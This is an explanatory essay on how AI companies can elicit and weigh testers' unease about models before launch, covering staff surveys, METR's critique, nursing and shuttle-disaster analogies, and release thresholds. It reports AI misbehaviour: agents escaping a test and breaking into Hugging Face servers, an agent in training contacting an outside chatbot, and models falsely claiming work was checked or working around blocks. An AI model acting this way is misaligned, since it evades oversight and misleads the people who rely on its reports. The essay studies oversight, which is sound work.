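AIWI explains the procedure fully but gives no figures for how many people have used it or how often the experts thought a concern was justified. The second figure would be especially useful as a rough measure of how well insiders' concerns hold up when examined by people with no stake in the company. But if only a handful of people have used the procedure, publishing even simple counts could help an employer guess who had asked.

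### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal protections may matter less to employees than what they see happen to colleagues. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang managed a safety programme.

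OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns and that an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said it never dismisses employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

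The three replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor, and say that the leak damaged their own work. Each also gave an account of the case against them:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
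- Wang said that the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She had received it for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that he did so with the knowledge of senior people, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

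Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers have given more detail, but they have an interest in how people see the case, and they may not know everything the company found. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little, but it has said too little for outsiders to check its version. Its general reference to sensitive information could mean anything from a serious leak to a misjudged email.

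All three had stated technical concerns, not an unexplained feeling, and the dispute is about how they handled information. SB 53 might not help them much. It protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly protect conversations with an outside evaluator or with staff at competing companies, which seem to have been at issue for Korbak and Balesni.

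The case bears on unease because it may make other employees less willing to voice theirs. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, nobody knows what is allowed. This could be true even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. Remaining employees saw three safety researchers leave abruptly, and if they don't know which rule was broken, they may decide it is safest to say less about everything.

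So far the evidence for such an effect is the researchers' own testimony. The effect may not be overwhelming. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, which suggests that open disagreement had been common and fairly safe. But the petition came before the dismissals, so it can't show how people behave now. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which would address one of the fears raised in the letter but not this one.

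Counting internal reports before and after 1 October wouldn't settle the matter, for the same reason that NASA can't calculate accident risks from its reports. A fall might mean that staff were frightened, or that the models had improved. An anonymous survey, ideally run by someone outside the company, could show more directly whether people had held back a concern in the past month. The letter also asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would probably reassure employees more than a general statement that the company welcomes dissent, because they could check their conduct against the rules.

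Fear makes silence harder to interpret. In the invented company with 100 updates, testers' silence lowered the probability of a fault from 5% to 2.6%. Suppose fear now leads testers to keep half their concerns to themselves, whether or not the update is faulty. They report unease about 30% of faulty updates instead of 60%, and 10% of sound ones instead of 20%. A report is as informative as before, with a likelihood ratio of 3, but silence lowers the probability only to 3.9%. A manager who didn't know that people were holding back would find a launch review with no reported concerns considerably more reassuring than they should.

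## How to question a worried developer and survey a team

If a manager asks a tester to explain their unease before anyone has recorded it, the questions can change it. A tester who is asked "Do you think it's being deceptive?" may adopt that explanation, and one who is asked "Are you sure?" may drop the matter. The order and wording of the questions therefore matter in both individual conversations and team surveys.

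### Questions for one person

The manager should first ask the tester for a rating, using the same scale for every tester and every model. One option is the percentage chance that the model has a fault serious enough to stop the launch. The tester writes the number down before giving reasons or hearing what colleagues think. The manager can then ask four questions, answered below by an invented tester who has spent two days with a new coding model and put the chance of such a fault at 15%.

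| Question | The tester's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you see? | The model fixed a bug in the billing code and reported that everything worked. |
| What did you expect? | The previous model would have listed the tests it had run. |
| What would remove the worry? | Logs showing that the model really runs the tests it claims to have run. |
| Which test would show it? | Set it 100 tasks on a machine where the tests can't run, and count how often it claims they passed. |

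The interviewer asks what the developer expected because, on Klein's account, unease comes from a broken expectation. Someone who had never used the previous model would have seen nothing odd in the billing report.

Asking what would remove the worry helps separate unease about this model from other objections. A tester who says no result could remove it may have a general fear about AI or a moral objection to the product.

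The last question can turn the unease into a finding that others can check. If the new model falsely claims success on 30 of the 100 tasks and the previous model did so on two, nobody needs to rely on the tester's feeling. If both models do so on two, this worry has lost most of its support, though the tester may have suggested the wrong test.

Some testers won't be able to answer every question. The manager should leave those answers blank and keep the rating, because a tester who can't give a reason for it hasn't withdrawn it. The tester can give a second rating at the end. If the company keeps both ratings, it can eventually find out which was more accurate.

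### Drawing out cues the expert can't list

People who can't explain how they know something in general can often describe what happened on a particular day. The critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published in 1989, relies on this. The interviewer goes through one real incident with the expert several times:

1. The expert chooses a case in which their judgement made a difference and tells the story without interruption.
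2. They build a timeline together, marking each point where the expert made a decision or began to see the situation differently.
3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what it reminded them of, and what they expected to happen next.
4. The interviewer changes the story. Would a beginner have noticed? What would the expert have done if one of the signs had been missing?

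Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used this method to draw out the cues neonatal nurses used to sense an infection before blood tests showed it. Klein describes one such case in *The Power of Intuition* (2003). An experienced nurse walked past a premature baby in a trainee's care and thought the baby looked "funny". A pinprick in the heel was still bleeding, the skin was slightly blotchy, the belly was a little rounded, and the baby's temperature had been drifting down for hours. The trainee had responded to the falling temperature by turning up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse called a doctor, who started antibiotics, and tests later confirmed an infection. None of the signs was alarming alone, so an interviewer has to ask about details that the expert might think too small to mention.

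Some of the signs of infection that Crandall and Getchell-Reiter collected were the opposite of those in adults. Infected adults tend to become more irritable, for example, while infected premature babies become less so. Crandall and another colleague later turned the signs into a training programme for new nurses.

The nurses chose cases in which their judgement had mattered, so the interviewers didn't learn how many healthy babies also had blotchy skin or a rounded belly. The list of signs was useful for teaching people where to look, but it couldn't provide a likelihood ratio for any of them. An AI company could partly correct for this gap by also interviewing testers about models that had worried them and turned out to be fine.

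### What worries ward nurses

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) made a similar list for adult patients in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. They reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses on general wards worry about a patient, extracted 170 descriptions, merged those that meant the same thing into 37 signs, and sorted the signs into ten groups.

| Group | Examples | Studies (of 18) |
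|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, unable to finish a sentence | 9 |
| Circulation | Pale, clammy or cold | 9 |
| Temperature | Fever, shivering | 3 |
| Mental state | Confused, lethargic | 9 |
| Agitation | Restless, pressing the buzzer more often | 10 |
| Pain | New or increasing pain | 8 |
| Unexpected course | Not recovering as expected | 7 |
| The patient's own report | Feeling unwell, a sense of impending doom | 2 |
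| The nurse's observation | Not the patient's normal face, a look in the eyes | 11 |
| Knowing without a rationale | Gut feeling | 11 |

Nurses can describe most of what they call worry once somebody asks. Many of the signs were small changes that would not trigger an alarm, such as breathing slightly faster than the day before. A tester might notice that a model has changed even though it still passes every test, so it is better to ask what is different than what is wrong.

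The last group covers cases where nurses can't name a sign. It appears in 11 of the 13 studies that explored nurses' own accounts, but in none of the five that analysed emergency calls. Perhaps nurses call for help only once they can point to something. Or they may call because of a gut feeling, and somebody then records a more respectable reason, much as Lerner thinks police officers do. Either way, a company that relied on formal reports would see less unexplained unease than its staff felt.

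*When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22 articles to work out what "worry" means on a ward. It describes four parts of worry: assessing the patient, sensing that something has changed, recognising a departure from the expected course, and using all this to reach a decision. Worry depends on knowing the patient. A nurse who has looked after a boisterous man for a week will notice when he turns sombre, but one who has just met him will not. An interviewer should therefore ask a tester which earlier models they know well.

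Byrne and colleagues also found that nurses often check a worry with a colleague before acting on it. This is sensible on a ward, but a tester's rating after such a conversation no longer reflects only their own impression. Nurses who felt supported tended to act early, while those who expected to be dismissed sometimes waited while the patient got worse. The analysis synthesizes published accounts, some of them not based on data, so it doesn't show how large these effects are.

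Neither review measured whether each sign predicts that a patient will deteriorate. A company could make its own list by collecting testers' descriptions of several models and merging the synonyms. Testers should describe the model in their own words before they see the list. Otherwise they may tick a familiar complaint that doesn't quite match what they noticed.

### Why the rating comes first

Asking people for reasons can make their judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered unrelated questions. The ratings of students who hadn't given reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' ranking, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had. In a second experiment, students who analysed their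 reasons for choosing a college course were less likely to pick courses that earlier students had rated highly.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people think of whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit those reasons. Similarly, a tester who vaguely senses that a model is unreliable may find it easiest to complain about its chatty tone, decide that this is trivial, and lower their rating of how concerned they are.

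In a related experiment in 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up. More than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment for a paper published in 2014 and confirmed the effect. Describing the face shortly before the line-up reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points.

These results may not apply fully to experienced testers. The jam tasters were students, and Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that explaining an attitude mostly disrupted it in people who knew little about the subject. The neonatal nurses' reasons were also valuable. But recording a rating before asking for reasons takes a few seconds, and the company then keeps the original judgement even if the explanation distorts the later one.

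### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a detailed case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. The model had reached the thresholds on most of the automated tests, so they could no longer rule out that ability. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

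The survey was about the model's capabilities, but a survey of unease could easily have the same faults. It asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

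Anthropic contacted all five respondents who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with thinking the model could replace a researcher. For example, they doubted that it could manage a week-long task even with human help, or reported that it had made them only slightly more productive. According to the company, each of the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic reported a final result of 0 out of 16.

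The system card reported both the original answers and the result after the follow-up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, gave only the follow-up result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic let METR see the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators concluded that the published evidence was inadequate. They had several objections to the survey:

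- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 1%.
- METR's own trials had made it doubt that staff can judge accurately how AI affects their work, especially how well a model they have barely used could perform with better tools.
- The title and opening line told staff that the survey would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
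- Only people whose answers implied more risk got a follow-up message, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form.
- Sixteen people is a small sample.

METR classified the first two as significant and the rest as minor. It had no reason to think the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of them.

The sample size matters even if every answer is accurate. Suppose Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and none of them thought the model could replace a researcher. If 17% of all its technical staff did think so, the chance of picking 16 who didn't would be 0.83^16, or about 5%. It would therefore be hard to rule out, from the survey alone, that one in six technical staff disagreed.

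METR also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and that one had not directly answered. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

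METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A conclusion can be correct even when the survey is poor, but Anthropic had to decide before those months of public use.

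Anthropic's explanation for the five answers is plausible, since someone who thinks a model can't handle a week-long task probably doesn't believe it can replace a researcher. But if several of the 16 people misread the question, it was probably unclear, and some of the other 11 may have misread it too. One of them might have thought a "drop-in replacement" had to be as good as the company's best junior researcher. The follow-up could not have caught that mistake, because nobody who answered "unlikely" was asked to clarify.

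### Following up only the worried

An invented example shows how one-sided follow-up lowers the count of alarms, even if nobody pressures anyone. Suppose that, after careful thought, five of a company's 16 testers would say that a new model worries them and 11 would say that it doesn't. They fill in a confusing form, and two of the worried testers tick "not worried" by mistake, while two of the others mistakenly tick "worried". The form still happens to show the right number of worried testers, five, but two of those five aren't worried.

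The manager now asks the testers to clarify their answers.

| | After the form | After asking only those who ticked "worried" | After asking everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Not worried | 11 | 13 | 11 |

If the manager talks only to those who ticked "worried", two of them correct their answers and the count falls to three. This makes the total less accurate, because the two worried testers who ticked the wrong box are still counted as "not worried". If one of the remaining three also backs down because the manager seems impatient to launch, the count falls to two.

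A follow-up that includes only worried people can never raise the number of worried people, so a fall in that number is weak evidence that the original count was too high. Anthropic's final count may still be right, because the five may all have misunderstood the question and the 11 may all have understood it.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic reported the answers without following up. It suspected the numbers would fall if it asked people to clarify, as they had in the previous survey. They might, but in that survey Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers could go down.

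Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on its daily use of the model. The official responsible for the judgement had talked to employees and watched how research was going, and didn't think the model was close to replacing researchers. Anthropic called this an informed decision, but acknowledged it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". A company's confidence in a model can therefore rest on tacit knowledge, just as a tester's unease can. The official could answer the same questions as a worried tester, including what result would change their mind.

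By June, the company was reporting counts of the model's mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has no section on a staff survey. The company still gave daily use the most weight in its judgement, but supported that judgement with examples from a sample of 886 uses. It had used Claude to search the records for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make, or that were clearly problems and seemed fixable, and grouped them by type. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping.

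These counts improve on a survey because people inside the company can reread the records and dispute the counts. Instead of a tester's feeling that a model overstates its work, the company has a rate, 16 cases in 886 or 1.8%, that it can compare with the next model's. But the counts don't include mistakes that Claude failed to recognise. They also don't show how close the model is to replacing a researcher, because nobody counted human researchers' mistakes in a similar way.

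### A better questionnaire

People should answer in private before they discuss the model. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as the number of murders in a year, and let some of them see other people's answers between rounds. Among those who did, the estimates moved closer together but the group as a whole became no more accurate, and the students became more confident. A manager who asks each person in turn at a launch meeting risks the same result, especially if a senior engineer speaks first.

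Discussion is still useful after everyone has answered, because one tester may have seen something the others missed. In the IDEA protocol, a procedure for questioning groups of experts, people make a private estimate, discuss everyone's anonymous answers, and then make a second private estimate. In the second round, people can use what they have learned without having to defend their first answer.

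A short questionnaire based on these lessons and METR's recommendations could ask:

1. Which version of the model did you use, for how many hours, and for what kinds of work?
2. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that we would find a fault serious enough to withdraw the model within three months of release?
3. How does it differ from the last model you used, for better or worse?
4. Which exchange with the model most affected your answer to question 2?
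5. What result would raise your percentage, and what result would lower it?

The first question addresses a problem Anthropic had in choosing whom to survey. Its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model have little basis for an opinion. If the form records how much each person has used the model, the company can survey both groups and report their answers separately. It can also set aside answers about an outdated version. Some of the experience behind the Opus 4.6 survey came from versions other than the final one.

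If people can write in any percentage, they can distinguish 1% from 40%, but some will write 50% when they mean they have no idea, as Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999. The form should therefore include a "don't know" box, and the company should report how many people ticked it. The form's title should name the model without suggesting which answer would allow the launch.

Someone with no stake in the launch date should conduct the follow-up interviews and ask everyone the same questions, whether they gave a high or low percentage. That person can interview everyone on a team of 16. On a larger team, they can interview everyone who gave a high figure and a random sample of the rest, then scale up the results from the sample.

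Suppose 100 people answer, and ten of them put the chance of a serious fault at 20% or more. The interviewer talks to all ten, and three lower their figure below 20%. The interviewer also talks to 15 of the other 90, and one raises theirs above 20%. Each of those 15 stands for six people, so the estimate is 13 worried people, made up of seven of the original ten and about six of the others. A company that had followed up only the high answers would have reported seven. The estimate of 13 is rough because almost half of it depends on one person's change of mind. The company should therefore publish the original ten alongside it and explain how it got from ten to 13.

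## How much weight unease should get in a release decision

After a company collects its testers' ratings, someone has to use them to estimate how likely a serious fault is, then decide which response that probability justifies. The example used throughout this section, including its figures, is invented.

A company plans to release a new coding model next Thursday. The model has passed its formal evaluations. Mara, an engineer who has spent two weeks giving it long unsupervised jobs, feels that something is wrong with it. Nobody else has used it that way yet.

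### From a base rate to a probability

The company has released 200 earlier models and updates that passed their evaluations, and it had to withdraw eight of them because of a serious fault. The base rate of serious faults is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. Before each launch, an experienced tester noted whether they felt uneasy. Testers felt uneasy about three of the eight faulty releases (37.5%) and 24 of the 192 sound ones (12.5%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If Mara is about as good as those testers, her unease raises the odds of a serious fault to 3 to 24, a probability of about 11%.

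Both inputs could easily be wrong, so it helps to vary them.

| Base rate after passing the evaluations | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
| 4% | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the tester. If the company has just changed its training method, its record of 200 releases may be a poor guide, and a manager might reasonably start from a figure well above 4%. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, because it depends on only eight faulty releases. If testers had felt uneasy about two of them, the ratio would be 2 and the probability 8%. If they had felt uneasy about four, the probability would be 14%. A manager should therefore treat Mara's report as raising the probability to around 10%.

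### Why the evaluations have to come first

The company's records also cover 32 faulty models that failed their evaluations and never reached a launch decision. Most had blatant faults, and testers felt uneasy about 29 of the 32. Across all 40 faulty models, testers felt uneasy about 32, or 80%. Dividing that by the same false-alarm rate of 12.5% gives a likelihood ratio of 6.4.

A manager who used 6.4 for Mara's report would calculate a probability of 21%, nearly twice the right answer. That ratio is higher because testers are good at noticing blatant faults, but the evaluations have already removed the models that had them. The manager needs the ratio among models that passed, just as the Flemish researchers looked separately at children whose clinical impression was reassuring.

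The manager should also ask whether Mara had seen the test scores. If she feels uneasy because she knows the model only just passed its honesty evaluation, her report repeats information the company already has. The low score may deserve attention, but the manager shouldn't count it twice.

### A second and third worried colleague

Two more engineers, Owen and Jun, now try the model on long jobs, and both feel uneasy. If the three formed their impressions independently, the manager can multiply their likelihood ratios. With two uneasy testers, the combined ratio is 9 and the probability is 27%. With three, the ratio is 27 and the probability is 53%.

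The reports are independent if knowing that Mara is uneasy doesn't make Owen's unease any more likely, either among faulty models or among sound ones. They aren't independent if Owen and Jun talked to Mara first. Suppose that half of the testers who would otherwise have felt fine become uneasy when they hear about her worry. Owen would then report unease about 69% of faulty models and 56% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If Jun is just as suggestible, the three reports together give a probability of 16%, compared with 53% for three independent reports.

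The engineers' unease can also have a common cause even if they never discussed it. All three may have used the same faulty version of the software that lets the model run its tools, or they may all dislike the model's new tone. The manager could ask Jun to repeat the work with different software, which would be more informative than asking a fourth person to repeat it with the same software.

The number of people who felt fine also matters. Suppose nine more engineers independently try the model on long jobs and none feels uneasy. Each comfortable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 (62.5% divided by 87.5%), and nine of them almost cancel out three independent worried ones. The probability of a fault falls from 53% to about 5%. On average, a sound model would worry 1.5 of 12 testers and a faulty one 4.5, so the manager learns very little from three worried testers out of 12.

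### When silence is reassuring

Nine engineers' comfort with the model is reassuring only if they would have noticed the fault and said so. The manager should therefore not count anyone who used the model only for short questions.

Some faults may also be impossible to notice in ordinary use. Suppose half the faults that get past the evaluations are of this kind. Testers' comfort can only rule out the other half, so the probability of a fault can't fall below about 2%, however many testers feel fine. A twentieth comfortable tester therefore lowers it much less than the second. The multiplication above treated every fault as equally noticeable, so it becomes less reliable as the number of testers grows.

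The company's log can show whether testers speak up. With a false-alarm rate of 12.5%, 12 testers should report unease about 15 times over ten sound releases. If the log has no reports from ten releases, testers are most likely keeping quiet, and their silence about the new model is almost no evidence that it is sound. The simplest remedy is to require every tester to rate their unease, so that those who are comfortable have to write down a low number.

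### What probability justifies which response

A response is worth its cost when

*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*

where *p* is the probability of a serious fault, *B* is the harm the response would avert if the fault is there, and *C* is what the response costs whether the fault is there or not. The ratio *C*/*B* is the action threshold. Lerner's test for a police search has the same form.

Suppose releasing the model with a serious fault would cause $100 million of harm, including harm to users and other people outside the company. The manager has six possible responses.

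| Response | Cost | Harm averted if the fault is there | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report | A few minutes | None directly | None |
| Question the tester | $1,000 | $5 million | 0.02% |
| Run a targeted test | $90,000 | $90 million, if it is the fault tested for | 0.1% |
| Hold the launch for a week of wider testing | $4 million | $50 million | 8% |
| Escalate to a safety committee and outside evaluators, with a month's delay | $10 million | $80 million | 20% |
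| Stop the release for good | $26 million | $100 million | 80% |

The manager can question Mara and finish the test before Thursday, so doing either doesn't rule out a delay. The manager can choose only one of a hold, an escalation and a cancellation, so the thresholds for escalating and cancelling come from comparing each with the response before it in that list. Escalating costs $6 million more than a short hold and averts $30 million more harm, so its threshold is 20%. Cancelling costs another $16 million and averts another $20 million, so its threshold is 80%. Cancelling would be worthwhile at 26% compared with launching on Thursday as if nothing had happened, but the manager has better options than either.

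| What the manager knows | Probability of a serious fault | Most costly response it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Mara alone is uneasy | 11% | Short hold |
| Mara and Owen are uneasy, independently | 27% | Escalation |
| All three are uneasy, independently | 53% | Escalation |
| All three are uneasy, but Owen and Jun had heard about Mara's worry | 16% | Short hold |
| Three are uneasy and nine comfortable, all independently | 5% | Targeted test |

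At 11%, holding the release for a week gains about $1.6 million on average, while cancelling it loses about $15 million. Even independent worries from three colleagues don't justify cancelling it.

The 4% base rate was far above the 0.1% threshold for a targeted test, but it covered every fault the model might have. If there are 50 equally likely kinds of fault, each has a probability of only 0.08%, which is too low to justify a test and may explain why the company hadn't run one. In her interview, Mara says that the model reports success without listing the tests it ran. If her report justifies assigning 7 of the 11 percentage points to false claims of success, a test for that fault is worth about $6.3 million and costs $90,000. Unease can therefore be valuable because it helps developers choose which fault to test for, even when it raises the overall probability only a little.

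If the test finds false claims, the company can rely on that finding instead of Mara's feeling. If the test would have caught 90% of such faults and finds none, the probability of a fault drops to about 5%, which is below the threshold for a hold, and the company can launch on Thursday. If the test could not have been finished in time, the 11% probability would have justified delaying the launch by a week to run it.

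The thresholds also depend on whose losses the manager counts. The company bears the losses from a delay, while users bear much of the harm from a bad launch. A manager who counted only a tenth of the harm would hold the launch for a week only if the probability reached 80%.

Every threshold falls when the potential harm is much greater. If the fault could do $10 billion of harm and the costs stayed the same, a hold would be justified at 0.08%, escalation at 0.2% and cancellation at 0.8%. If the base rate for such a fault is 0.1%, the company should hold the launch even before hearing from Mara. A likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability to 0.3% and justify escalation, but her unease about a catastrophic fault probably deserves a ratio much closer to 1, because she has never had the chance to learn what using such a model is like. For the worst dangers, the decision depends almost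 entirely on the stakes and on a base rate that nobody knows.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA managers held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, about launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast overnight low was 18°F (−8°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. One of them, Boisjoly, recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he was thinking of the previous coldest launch, a year earlier. He had inspected the boosters afterwards and found that a lot of gas had blown past the seals. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on that flight.

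The evidence was patchy, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and NASA's managers attacked it. Boisjoly testified that they asked him to quantify his concern. He couldn't, but he told them that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

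The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch didn't know about Thiokol's original written advice, or that its engineers still objected. The Commission thought the officials would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, told the Commission that the engineers had found themselves trying to prove that the boosters wouldn't work. Normally, he said, NASA expected them to show that the boosters would work.

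NASA later spent about $1.7 billion on a replacement shuttle. If waiting a day for warmer weather had cost $5 million, about a 0.3% chance of disaster would have justified the wait, even before counting seven lives. By asking for proof, the managers in effect raised this action threshold to nearly 100%.

Better evidence was also available that night. The engineers had compared only the flights with seal damage. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

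Boisjoly's concern was stronger than informal unease, since he could name the part, the mechanism and the temperature. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed NASA's ordinary rules for technical arguments, rather than gambling with lives as the usual story has it. Thiokol's case looked weak under those rules, and years of flying with damaged seals had made the damage seem acceptable. If Vaughan is right, the problem is harder to fix than one reckless meeting, because a standard of evidence that suits routine disputes can be far too strict when lives are at stake and a delay would do little harm.

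### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam was up to 27 inches long, according to NASA (2013), and hit the shuttle's left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Engineers couldn't tell from the launch film how bad the damage was, so some wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

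They didn't get the pictures. The official inquiry, as reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. One of those opportunities was an e-mail in which an engineer, Rodney Rocha, asked whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts that nobody answered it. The New York Times (2003) reported that NASA withdrew one request and that a senior official turned down an outside agency's offer of help. It also reported that Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, said she never learned of the requests. According to the inquiry, she heard that somebody wanted pictures and asked other managers whether there was a requirement for them, but didn't ask the engineers studying the strike.

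The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that these engineers ended up "having to prove that the situation was unsafe". They couldn't get the pictures they needed as proof without already having that proof. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, and its crew of seven died.

In terms of the ladder, the engineers had asked for a targeted test, but the managers applied a standard that would have been strict even for a cancellation. Furniss reported that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress nobody knew whether the pictures would have changed the outcome. The Board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been challenging but feasible. Even a modest chance of saving seven people would have justified taking some photographs.

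Both inquiries began with a disaster, so they are poor evidence of how often engineers' worries are correct. They are still good evidence of what happens when managers set the same standard of proof for every response.

### What a safety case does with a doubt

OpenAI has said it wants to put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

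In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports the company's view that asking for stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to proceed. Under a similar rule, Thiokol would have had to show that the seals would hold at 18°F, and it wouldn't have mattered that Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern.

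OpenAI responds quickly to events that its monitors can detect. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how, on 20 September, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In this case, though, there was a recorded event to check. Staff can propose incidents for public disclosure, and a Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, but a tester who has only a bad feeling has no incident to propose.

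*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) says that OpenAI has introduced clearer rules for when to escalate concerns, but doesn't explain them. The procedure also needs to include the company's 2025 promise to block launches based on qualitative signals. In other industries, engineers who write safety cases keep a list of "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a particular step in the argument. Mara's unease could go on such a list. If the safety case relies on the model reporting its work honestly, the writers would have to test that claim or explain why they accept the doubt.

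A safety case can still be a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI company whose safety case relies on its evaluations could make the same mistake if the people writing the case treat a tester's doubt as something to explain away.

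In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) doubts that companies should pace AI development by safety thresholds at all. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, and thinks contested judgement calls about blocking models are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland seems right about the judgement calls, but Mara's manager would still have to decide what to do on Thursday even if research computing were limited.

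### Objections

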